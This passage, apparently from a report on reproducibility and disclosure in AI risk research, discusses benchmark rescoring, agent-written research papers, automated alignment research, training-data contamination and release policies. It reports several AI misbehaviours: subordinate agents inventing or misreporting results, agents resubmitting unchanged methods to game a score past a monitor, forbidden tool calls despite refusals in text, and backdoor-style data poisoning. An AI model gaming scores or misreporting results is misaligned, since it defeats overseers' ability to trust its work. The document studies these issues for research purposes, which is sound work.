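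On SWE-bench Verified, the weaker of two agents submitted no repair for 50 of 500 tasks, and the stronger agent submitted none for four. The stronger agent led by 15.6 points when missing repairs counted as failures and by 13.3 when they were excluded. These gaps imply that excluding missing repairs raised the weaker agent's score by about 2.6 points and the stronger agent's by about 0.3. A team could therefore make the weaker agent look better by excluding missing repairs, without changing any outputs.

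Masters and colleagues conclude that scoring rules matter more as tasks become more complex. That is plausible, but they used only six benchmarks, and each difference depends on which rules they compared. In risk studies, answering a yes-or-no question about plausibility is probably more like answering the science questions, while judging whether an agent behaved safely over a long task is probably more like scoring τ-bench.

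### New questions for old runs

Researchers can also use published runs to answer questions that the original team didn't ask. Masters and colleagues tried this with four public archives, without rerunning any models.

The first came from GAP, a test of how agents that use tools respond to harmful requests. Of 4,855 responses with safe text, 1,002 (20.6%) included a forbidden tool call. In 997 of those, the agent refused the request in its text, so a safety score based on text alone would have missed the problem. Masters and colleagues present this as a finding that the original report left out. It may be less new than they suggest, since the GAP paper's title states that text safety does not transfer to tool-call safety, and its data have a field named "gap".

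Two other archives suggest that longer attempts tend to fail. In MAESTRO, a collection of runs by teams of agents, the median failed run used 78,523 tokens and the median successful run 11,586. In 908 attempts to prove mathematical theorems, all 44 that took one step succeeded, compared with 74 of the other 864. As Masters and colleagues acknowledge, neither pattern shows that extra work causes failure, because hard problems take longer and agents fail at them more often. The fourth archive held pairs of runs on 20 crosswords. Abandoning unpromising branches early cut the average number of distinct actions from 49 to 29 and raised the average score from 0.32 to 0.44.

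These reanalyses needed more than final answers, and Masters and colleagues rejected many other archives that lacked usable records. Their own release has 21 exports. They class 17 as traces, but only 11 of those hold complete multi-step runs. Five hold single questions with their answers, and one holds timings, statuses and token counts without a full transcript. The other four exports, which include the GAP and theorem-proving data, hold labels, partial logs or verdicts. These are enough to repeat the paper's calculations but not to support open-ended new ones.

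A larger collection, covering 25 sources, is available only to people who build it on their own computers. Masters and colleagues don't give a specific reason, but they say they left out original datasets whose terms forbid redistribution, so licences may explain some of the difference. File size is a less likely reason, because one of the public exports is already more than four gigabytes. Rollout cards have a place for recording why something is missing, and one line there for each absent source would have explained the omissions.

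### Research that runs but doesn't hold up

Rescoring works when the outputs are sound and only the counting is in dispute, but when an agent also designs the study, the fault may lie in the design. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each paper's original authors then reviewed the agent's version as they would a conference submission.

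One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by adjusting its weights. The other was how to build an alarm for when a model that makes predictions from tables becomes less accurate on new data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and access to powerful processors.

The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6. The engineering was good. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, fixed their own computing problems, and supplied a single script to reproduce all the results. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result, but the agent in charge caught each one before the final draft.

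Most of the reviewers' objections concerned things that a working script can't reveal.

| Fault | Would rerunning the code reveal it? | What would |
|---|---|---|
| The agent picked the personality traits by hand | No | Asking why it chose those traits |
| It trained the model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting typical words | No, the same inflated score would return | Comparing the word list with the training text |
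| It tried a few warning signals inside the table model and concluded that none could help | No | Comparing the conclusion with the list of signals tried |
| The paper described its alarm in two incompatible ways | Not from the results alone | Reading the code to see which version ran |
| The recommended alarm closely resembled earlier work | No | Knowing the literature |

The logs record how much of its planned time each agent used, which is in neither the code nor the papers. The agent working on personality had planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches and abandoned them all within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before its original deadline. A reader who saw only that agent's paper might think its negative result came from a long search.

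The logs also show that the AI reviewer the agents consulted never recommended acceptance over fifteen rounds of revision, and that it raised many of the objections the human reviewers made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues point out that, because both papers were bad, nobody can tell whether the AI reviewer recognises quality or rejects everything.

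Outsiders can check some of this. Kirgis and colleagues released both human reviews, the agents' code repositories and the logs, but they withheld the detailed logs and the agent's paper for one question because the original paper on it is still unpublished. This must be the table question, because the personality paper has since come out. Readers can see the harsh review of the agent's paper on that question, but not the paper itself.

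An outside review of the personality paper would be valuable because the reviewers were not independent. They co-authored the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the questions in their own way. Some members of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The team repeated the table experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, but these are still one team's judgments on two questions.

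### Research with a score to improve

Agents do better when a program can score each attempt. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten failures that already have public tests, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for training methods that would remove it from a small open-weight model. Each method trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored the result.

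The score on each test is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If training raises a model's score from 0.60 to 0.80, it closes 0.20 / 0.40, or half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests. A method that closes 0.50, 0.50 and 0.04 of the gap on three tests gets

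(0.50 × 0.50 × 0.04)^(1/3) = 0.22,

whereas the ordinary average would be 0.35. An agent therefore gains little by doing well on two tests and neglecting the third. The evaluator also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's performance on mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents never saw. The gains held in larger models, up to 4.7 times the size, and in nearly all of the simulated conversations that the team used as a further check.

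Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers had at most eight hours and only one attempt, so they couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents also had little to beat on three of the failures, where no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

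The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and Chen and colleagues warn that this biases it upwards. Suppose all 150 methods were equally good and chance moved each score by a standard deviation of two points. The highest score would then be about 2.6 standard deviations, or five points, above the true value. Rescoring the winner on new material removes this bias, so the simulated conversations, which the team didn't use to choose the winner, are better evidence than the leaderboard.

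The agents kept unusually useful records. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and the system froze the text before anyone saw a result. A second model checked each paper against the code and rejected it if the two differed. The records therefore resemble preregistrations for 1,601 methods, including the ones that failed.

A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score through random variation. The monitor used the same model as the agents, so it may share their blind spots, and the 2.4% is best treated as a minimum.

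Chen and colleagues link to a public repository for their code and benchmarks. They don't state beside the link whether it also holds all 1,601 short papers and their scores, which an outsider would need to study the failures. The team ran the tests described above itself and doesn't mention a replication by anyone else. Replicating the main experiments should be affordable, since they used small open-weight models and cost about $4 per agent-hour in model calls. Outsiders can't repeat another experiment, on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, unless Anthropic gives them access to that version.

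### Claims that a program can verify

The tests that Chen and colleagues used are only proxies for how a model behaves in real use, whereas in mathematics a program can check the claim itself. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, presents solutions to ten long-standing problems. A model produced the arguments, and people at OpenAI helped to write them up and translate them into Lean. In this formal language, a program checks that each step follows from earlier ones. Users can mark an unproved step with "sorry" and carry on, but the released files contain no such markers, according to Quartz (2026).

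A reader who distrusts the model, the company and the 249-page manuscript can run the checker. The reader then only has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, which is usually much quicker than reading the proof.

There is no such quick check for proofs written in ordinary prose. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which shares a model's attempts at ten research-level problems, acknowledges that the attempts' correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Even specialists can miss a gap in a proof.

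Most risk claims are even further from a formal proof, since no program can check whether "booking agents delay care" is true. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how, even if no model sabotages the work, safety studies of questions that people find hard to judge could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. The two papers that Kirgis and colleagues tested were easy cases because experts saw the faults, but a better-written paper with the same circular measure might have passed.

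Teams can still check parts of a risk claim with a program. For scenario 017, in which the agent double-books a surgeon, the team could build a simulated calendar, send two requests for the same slot, and have a script count the clashes. Anyone with the files could repeat the test. It would show whether the agent makes the mistake in the simulation, but not whether a receptionist would catch it or whether a patient would wait a month.

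### Hypotheses that didn't survive

Failed attempts also matter more for risk claims than for proofs. The software developer Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many problems it had tried and failed to solve. That number would show how reliably the model solves hard problems, but it doesn't affect whether the ten proofs are correct. The credibility of a statistical finding, by contrast, depends on how many other hypotheses the team tested.

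Suppose a model proposes 200 hypotheses about hospitals that use booking agents, such as "they have more missed follow-up appointments". A team tests each one against hospital records and counts a result as significant if it would arise less than 5% of the time by chance. Suppose also that all 200 are true nulls, which means that the agents make no difference to any of these outcomes. The team should still expect

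200 × 0.05 = 10

significant results. If the tests are independent, the chance of getting at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰⁰ = 99.996%.

If the team publishes only those ten, each with its statistics and a plausible explanation from the model, readers will see ten risks that all passed a test. A log of the other 190 would let them see that ten is the number of passes expected by chance.

The log is just as useful when some of the risks are real. If a team publishes 25 significant results after testing 200 hypotheses, chance could account for up to ten of them on average, compared with at most one or two if it tested only 30. The published results could be identical in both cases, so readers need to know how many hypotheses the team tested to judge how far to trust the results.

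Readers who know the number of tests can also correct for it. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 200 tests, the threshold becomes 0.025%, and the chance of even one false positive falls to about 5%, but the team will miss more of the real effects. Alternatively, the team could retest the ten results that passed on records from other hospitals. If all ten were false positives, only 0.5 would pass again on average, although there would still be about a 40% chance that at least one did.

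Selective reporting can also hide whole papers that failed. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to conferences and announce only the acceptances. The number of attempts is known for one system, AI Scientist-v2. Three of its papers went to a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Reporting all three attempts gives a much clearer idea of the system's ability than reporting only the successful one.

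The duty to report null results in Navaie's code would cover hypotheses that a team tested and rejected, but a useful log lists every hypothesis in its original wording, along with the planned test and the result of each run, including repeated runs like the 26 that the monitor caught. It also records when and why the team dropped a hypothesis. The count of tests should include any hypotheses that the team quietly dropped as unpromising after looking at the records, but not those it discarded before seeing any data, which don't add to the false positives.

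## Harms of release, and ways to limit access

Publishing a full archive of prompts, replies and abandoned hypotheses can harm people. One reply might help a criminal, a free-text comment might reveal which worker criticised an employer's software, and a script might expose the computer of whoever runs it to attack. These problems need different remedies. If a team withholds everything because a few replies are dangerous, it also withholds harmless material such as its labels and counting scripts.

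### Hazardous prompts and scenarios

In 2022, Urbina and colleagues reported that a model they used to design drugs had proposed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules, including known nerve agents, in under six hours. They withheld the list of molecules. Readers could still learn that drug-design models carry this risk, but the toxicity was a model's prediction, and without the list they couldn't check how many of the molecules would really be poisonous.

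Few generated risk scenarios come close to teaching a reader how to carry out an attack. In scenario 031, for example, a hospital's booking agent reads a diagnosis to the wrong caller, which doesn't show anyone how to attack the hospital. The risk of a release depends on how much it adds to what readers could already get. If a team publishes its prompts and the model is still on sale, anyone can generate similar scenarios for a few dollars, so withholding the originals protects very little.

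The labels on risk scenarios may be more useful to an attacker than the text. An attacker would find little of use in a thousand unsorted scenarios, but ratings would show which ones security experts found most plausible and most damaging. Teams should therefore review a hazardous scenario's text, prompt and ratings together.

None of the studies described so far reports that anyone used a published scenario to cause harm. This is only weak evidence that no one has, because people who misuse a scenario rarely disclose where they found it.

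### Test items that enter training data

Developers train models on text from the web, which may include the public tests later used to evaluate those models. To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new arithmetic problems in 2024 in the style of GSM8K, a well-known public test, and kept them private. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, but the leading models showed little sign of a drop.

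Contamination matters for a risk study when others reuse its labelled scenarios as a test. For example, outsiders need the 120 "no-risk" pairs from the LITMUS study to check the false-alarm rate, but a model trained on the pairs and their answers may output "no risk" from memory without assessing them.

One remedy is to publish part of a test and keep the rest private. If a model does much better on the public part, its training data probably included the answers. This comparison needs a fairly large test, because with 100 items in each part and a model that gets about 75% right, chance alone can produce a gap of 12 percentage points.

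Keeping items private also means outsiders must trust whoever holds them. Epoch AI, a research institute, kept most of its FrontierMath problems private, but it disclosed in January 2025 that OpenAI had funded the test and had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions. An independent reviewer should check the private half, because outsiders can't find mistakes in items they can't read.

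A canary string is a safeguard that takes less work. It is a long random marker that the team puts in every file so that developers can find those files in their training data and remove them. The makers of BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language-model tests released in 2022, put one in their task files. OpenAI nevertheless reported in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data, and it left BIG-bench out of its results. Developers can choose not to filter for the marker, and a search for it will miss a table that someone has copied into a blog post without it.

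A canary can also help detect a leak. A model that can complete the random string was trained on text containing it, though perhaps only a page that discussed the canary. For extra protection, a team can put the files in an encrypted archive and publish the password beside it. Web crawlers will usually miss the contents, but a person can open them in a few seconds.

### Accounts of misbehaving AI

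Releasing the scenarios could also do harm even if nobody uses them as a test. Models learn what "an AI" is like partly from what people write about AI, so training on thousands of stories about deceptive agents might make later models more deceptive.

Hu and colleagues at Anthropic tested a version of this idea in January 2025. They trained models on invented documents claiming that the company's model, Claude, tends to engage in reward hacking, or getting a high score in ways its designers didn't intend. The documents discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. Models trained on them sought reward more often than models trained on documents claiming the opposite. Further training like that given to commercial models removed the most serious behaviour, but some subtler effects on the models' reasoning remained.

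In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying how much of the training text discussed AI behaviour. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not eliminate them.

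These experiments show that such text can influence a model, but they are weaker evidence of the effect of publishing one study. The researchers added invented documents in bulk and used models far smaller than leading commercial ones. A thousand scenarios of 100 words each come to roughly 130,000 tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, so the scenarios would make up about one in 115 million of them.

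Dilution among other training data doesn't always prevent harm, because a small number of documents can sometimes affect a model. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that 250 planted documents could create a narrow fault in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although those documents, unlike ordinary risk scenarios, were designed to cause it.

The evidence is therefore too weak to justify hiding scenarios from human readers. A canary string suits this case because it lets developers exclude the files from training data while everyone else can still read them. However, a model trained on nothing about AI failures could be worse at helping people study them.

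### Experts who can be recognised

Protecting privacy can conflict more directly with letting others check a study. For example, in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate the 24 risks in the MIT repository's taxonomy. They ran a three-round Delphi study in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the panel's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The experts made the ratings, and language models helped to summarise their comments.

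For each risk in their field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The top level included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming organisations and governments took no further measures against AI risks, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average probability of at least 10% of causing catastrophe within five years. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. Assuming "pragmatic" measures, the average stayed above 10% for five risks.

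The study's main public page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gives the definitions and charts the average probabilities. A companion page, MIT's *Delphi findings*, shows the percentage of responses at each severity level. These summary figures are enough for only some checks.

| Question | Can a reader answer it from the totals? |
|---|---|
| Do 18 of the 24 averages reach 10%? | Yes |
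| How many would reach 15%? | Yes |
| Do a few very worried experts account for a high average? | No |
| Did individual experts move towards the majority between rounds? | No |
| Do experts who fear one risk also fear the others? | No |

The third question could change how readers interpret the result. Suppose 40 experts rate a risk. If 36 of them give a 5% chance of catastrophe and four give 95%, the average is

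(36 × 5% + 4 × 95%) / 40 = 14%.

An average of 14% across 40 experts could come from all 40 giving 14%, or from nine in ten putting the risk well below the 10% line and the rest putting it much higher. Some averages are also close to the line, such as the 12.8% for false information, which has a 95% interval from 8.9% to 18.1%. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that 10% is only a reference level and that small changes to the severity scale could move risks across it.

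Readers would also need to know how many experts chose each answer to resolve an inconsistency in how consensus is defined. In the results section, experts count as agreeing on an actor's vulnerability if 90% of ratings were within one point of the median. In the methods section, more than 60% must also be exactly on the median. If 50 experts choose 4, 25 choose 3 and 25 choose 5, they agree under the first rule but not the second.

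Saeri and colleagues' paper does not make clear whether outsiders can get the experts' individual ratings. They write that they reported the experts' contributions "only in aggregate", but also that all the data are public on the Open Science Framework, a repository for research files. The paper also prints individual experts' comments without their names, which is not strictly aggregate reporting.

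The ratings need careful handling because someone could trace them to individual experts. The paper's public record lists 188 authors, many of whom served on the panel, and the acknowledgements name more than 50 other participants. Anyone trying to identify the expert behind a row would start with a list of likely names. Only about 57 of the experts came from outside Europe and North America, so a column for country would identify some of them almost at once. An expert who works for an AI company might not want the company to know that they gave its products a high chance of causing a catastrophe.

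Removing the names and countries wouldn't be enough to keep the experts anonymous. Each expert rated severity only for the risks they said they knew about. There are almost 17 million (2²⁴) possible selections from 24 risks, so an expert's selection could identify them, just as a rater's age and education can.

A safer option would be to publish a separate list of ratings for each risk, with the ratings shuffled and personal details removed. Readers could then calculate medians and see whether a few experts had raised an average, but they couldn't follow one person from list to list. The shortest list would have ratings from 34 experts. Readers couldn't check how an individual's ratings relate to one another, but an independent statistician could run those checks on the full data and publish the results.

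### Text that belongs to someone else

A study's source material is often copyrighted, and a model's replies may quote copyrighted text. A team that labels news articles about AI incidents can usually publish its labels, but it may need each publisher's permission to share the articles. Teams usually release the labels with each article's link, headline and date instead of its full text.

Links are a poor substitute for an archive because many stop working. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38% of a sample of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. A team can deposit a private copy with a library if the law allows it, or publish short extracts that support each label. Releasing everything and waiting for complaints is worse, because other people's work may come to depend on files that are later removed. In 2023 the host of Books3, a collection of pirated books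 that several developers had used to train models, removed it after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group.

Text written entirely by a model may have no copyright owner. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone generally don't give a user enough control over the output to make them its author. An open licence may therefore have no legal effect on model-written scenarios in the United States, although it can still cover the codebook, the team's notes and possibly its selection of scenarios. Teams should also check the model provider's terms, which may restrict what people do with the output.

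### Unsafe code in research files

Reviewers who award artefact badges don't normally check whether the code is safe to run. Nanda Rani and Christian Rossow examined this gap in *Beyond Reproducibility*, which first appeared in May 2026 and shares its main title with the study of model probabilities mentioned earlier. They ran two automatic scanners on 1,388 artefacts containing code, all from papers at four leading security conferences between 2023 and 2025.

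The scanners produced 132,431 warnings, most of which nobody has checked. For each of the 50 most widespread types, Rani and Rossow examined five warnings from different artefacts.

| Result | Warnings | Share of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | 138 | 55.2% |
| Safe in its current use, but worth improving | 102 | 40.8% |
| Plausible risk if someone reuses the code | 10 | 4.0% |

The abstract's main figure, that 44.8% of the findings are "security-relevant", combines the last two rows. It doesn't mean that 44.8% of the artefacts are dangerous, or even that 44.8% of all the warnings are correct, because the sample included five examples of each type of warning, however common the type was. Only ten of the 250 warnings in the sample pointed to a plausible risk.

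A small share can still matter when many people copy the code. GitHub users had copied the repositories in the study 23,280 times. The most exposed people are those who reuse a script in a setting it wasn't written for, such as a public website that accepts files from strangers.

Rani and Rossow also built a tool in which a language model reads the surrounding code and judges each warning. Its overall accuracy was again misleading. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, the tool assigned the correct label, out of three, to 92.4% of the warnings but found only four of the ten plausible risks. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6, it was less accurate overall, at 86%, but found nine of the ten and raised six false alarms. GPT-5.6 would be the better choice for a check before release, because a person can dismiss six false alarms in an afternoon. The check would cost around $18 per artefact, at about 19 cents per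 warning and an average of 95 warnings.

Risk studies can avoid many of these problems because their files are simple. Some Python data formats can run code when a program opens them, and a warning of this general kind appeared in 611 of the artefacts. Teams can publish the replies and labels as plain text tables instead. They should also search their logs for passwords and access keys for paid models.

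Other researchers need the exact software versions to reproduce a result, but old versions accumulate known security flaws. The scanners reported vulnerable third-party software in 605 artefacts. The best compromise is probably to list the original versions, warn readers that they are out of date, and explain how to run them in an isolated environment with no access to personal files.

### Redaction, vetted access and delay

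Redaction removes the dangerous part of a file and leaves the rest. It works well when the argument doesn't need the dangerous detail, such as a phone number in an interview, but badly when that detail is the finding. In December 2011 a US advisory board recommended that two papers on the transmission of bird flu leave out the methods needed to repeat the work. Officials struggled to find a practical way to give the full methods to scientists who needed them, and in March 2012 the board supported publishing revised versions. Researchers should therefore arrange access for reviewers before redacting anything in a risk study.

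Vetted access gives sensitive files only to people who have shown who they are and why they need the files. It needs a written procedure, because promises to share data on request are often not kept. Gabelica and colleagues (2022) requested data from 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had promised to share it, and only about 7% supplied it. A team can improve on this by naming someone outside the study to handle requests, setting a deadline for replies, and publishing the number of requests it refuses. Even then, vetted access depends on trust, because a person who has read a hazardous scenario can repeat it.

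The best-known delayed release in AI is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce misleading text in bulk, so it first released only a small version with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. OpenAI said then that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

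It is hard to tell whether the delay helped. Misuse might have been rare anyway, and two computer-science graduates had already released their own version of the full model in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing. The delay did give outside researchers time to study the smaller versions and work on detecting machine-written text. Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity.

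Delaying publication has worked better when someone can use the time to fix a specific problem. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Of the 376 flaws it reported between 2019 and 2021, companies had fixed 351 by early 2022. This model suits a scenario about a fault in one hospital's booking software, but not one about a general weakness in human judgment, because no company can issue a fix for that.

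### A disclosure ladder applied to 1,000 scenarios

Navaie combines these options in a four-level disclosure ladder to separate evidence for a claim from material that would help someone cause harm. Drug companies do something similar when they publish trial protocols and side-effect data but not the recipe for making the drug.

Suppose the booking study's team generates 1,000 scenarios and decides that 30 are hazardous. It might divide them as follows.

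| Level | What the team releases | Invented scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| L0, public | Data, code, evaluation scripts and total results | 970 |
| L1, public with redactions | The file without the dangerous details, and a logged reason | 18 |
| L2, controlled access | The full text, to vetted outsiders who agree to conditions | 8 |
| L3, delayed release | A notice and reason now, and the text once the risk has fallen | 4 |

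Before releasing a set of 1,000 scenarios, a team has to find the ones that are unsafe to publish. Suppose there are 30, and a model flags 27 of them with no false alarms. If people then read a random 100 of the 973 scenarios that the model marked as safe, they have only about a 28% chance of seeing any of the three it missed. Reading all 1,000 at a minute each takes about 17 hours, which is reasonable because nobody can reliably withdraw a file from the internet.

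Under Navaie's procedure, a committee must then approve each restriction. It includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer who did not work on the study, and at least one outside expert. They sign a form with five parts, and a missing part is a reason to refuse the restriction. For the eight scenarios at L2, it might read like this:

- **Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale:** someone outside the hospital could disrupt bookings at every hospital that uses the same agent.
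- **How plausible and how serious the harm is:** two security specialists think the scenarios would probably work, and urgent patients could wait longer.
- **Whether other measures would reduce the risk:** redaction would remove the parts that a reviewer needs to judge.
- **The disclosure level:** L2.
- **When to reconsider:** once the supplier has fixed the agent, or after 12 months, whichever comes first.

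A public log then records the level, the reason for the restriction, the kinds of material withheld, who can get access, the names of the people who signed, and the date for reconsideration. Anyone can appeal on the grounds that the restriction is too broad, the committee isn't independent enough, or the date for reconsideration has passed. A new committee hears the appeal, and at least half of its members must not have taken part in the original decision.

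These rules leave some room for decisions that favor the researchers or the company. The lead researcher has a vote on restricting their own work. For lower-tier claims, a company can replace the outside expert with its own safety team if the relevant knowledge is proprietary, and the independent reviewer can work for the company as long as they are independent of the study. Generated hypotheses are in the lowest tier, so a company could fill every seat with its own staff. A team that wants outsiders to trust its restrictions should include an external member anyway.

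The team should keep all 1,000 rows in its labelled matrix, even where it removes the text of hazardous scenarios. Suppose 50 scenarios, or 5.0%, are about deliberate misuse, and 30 scenarios are hazardous, including 24 of the misuse ones. If the team deleted the 30 hazardous rows, the share about misuse would fall to 26 out of 970, or 2.7%, making misuse look about half as common as it is.

Keeping the rows also lets readers calculate how much the hidden text could matter. If none of the 30 withheld scenarios were really about misuse, the share would be 26 out of 1,000, or 2.6%. If all 30 were, it would be 56 out of 1,000, or 5.6%. Withholding 30 of 1,000 texts leaves any category's share uncertain by at most three percentage points. If 300 of the public scenarios are about delayed care, it is more common than misuse whatever the hidden ones contain.

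The individual plausibility ratings of the 30 scenarios may need protection too, because they could show which scenarios are worth trying to reconstruct. The team could publish the category labels for each row but only the average plausibility rating for the group. It should also withhold any prompt that reliably produces the hazardous scenarios, and record this as a separate restriction.

### When "information hazard" hides weak work

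An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information. A team could easily abuse the term by presenting its public scenarios as harmless examples, claiming that its most important findings are too dangerous to show, and receiving credit for work that nobody has checked. Navaie warns that without a proper procedure, an exception for information hazards could become a cover for "selective opacity".

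Secrecy can hold back a field even when everyone acts honestly. Le cites an early analysis of why so little research existed on information security. The analysis found that companies' security was an unusually sensitive subject to study, and its main result was a failed attempt to test a theory with real data.

Navaie's form offers some protection, because the committee has to consider whether the harm is plausible. A scenario that makes no technical sense poses little danger, so it should be public. To withhold a scenario, the team must produce some evidence that it would work, which is much of what a critic would want to see. But the committee judges only whether a file is dangerous. A hazardous scenario can belong to a study with a biased prompt, careless labels and a misleading headline, and signatures and a public log would not reveal those flaws.

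The team can check which main results readers could verify by recalculating each one using only the public scenarios. In the example, delayed care is still more common than misuse, so readers can accept that finding without trusting the committee. They can't confirm that 5% of scenarios involve misuse, because nearly half of the misuse scenarios are hidden. The team should then have an outsider with L2 access label the 30 hidden scenarios without seeing the original labels, and publish that person's name and how often the two sets of labels agreed. If no outsider can do this, the team should report misuse as a range from 2.6% to 5.6% and leave the 5% figure out of its abstract.
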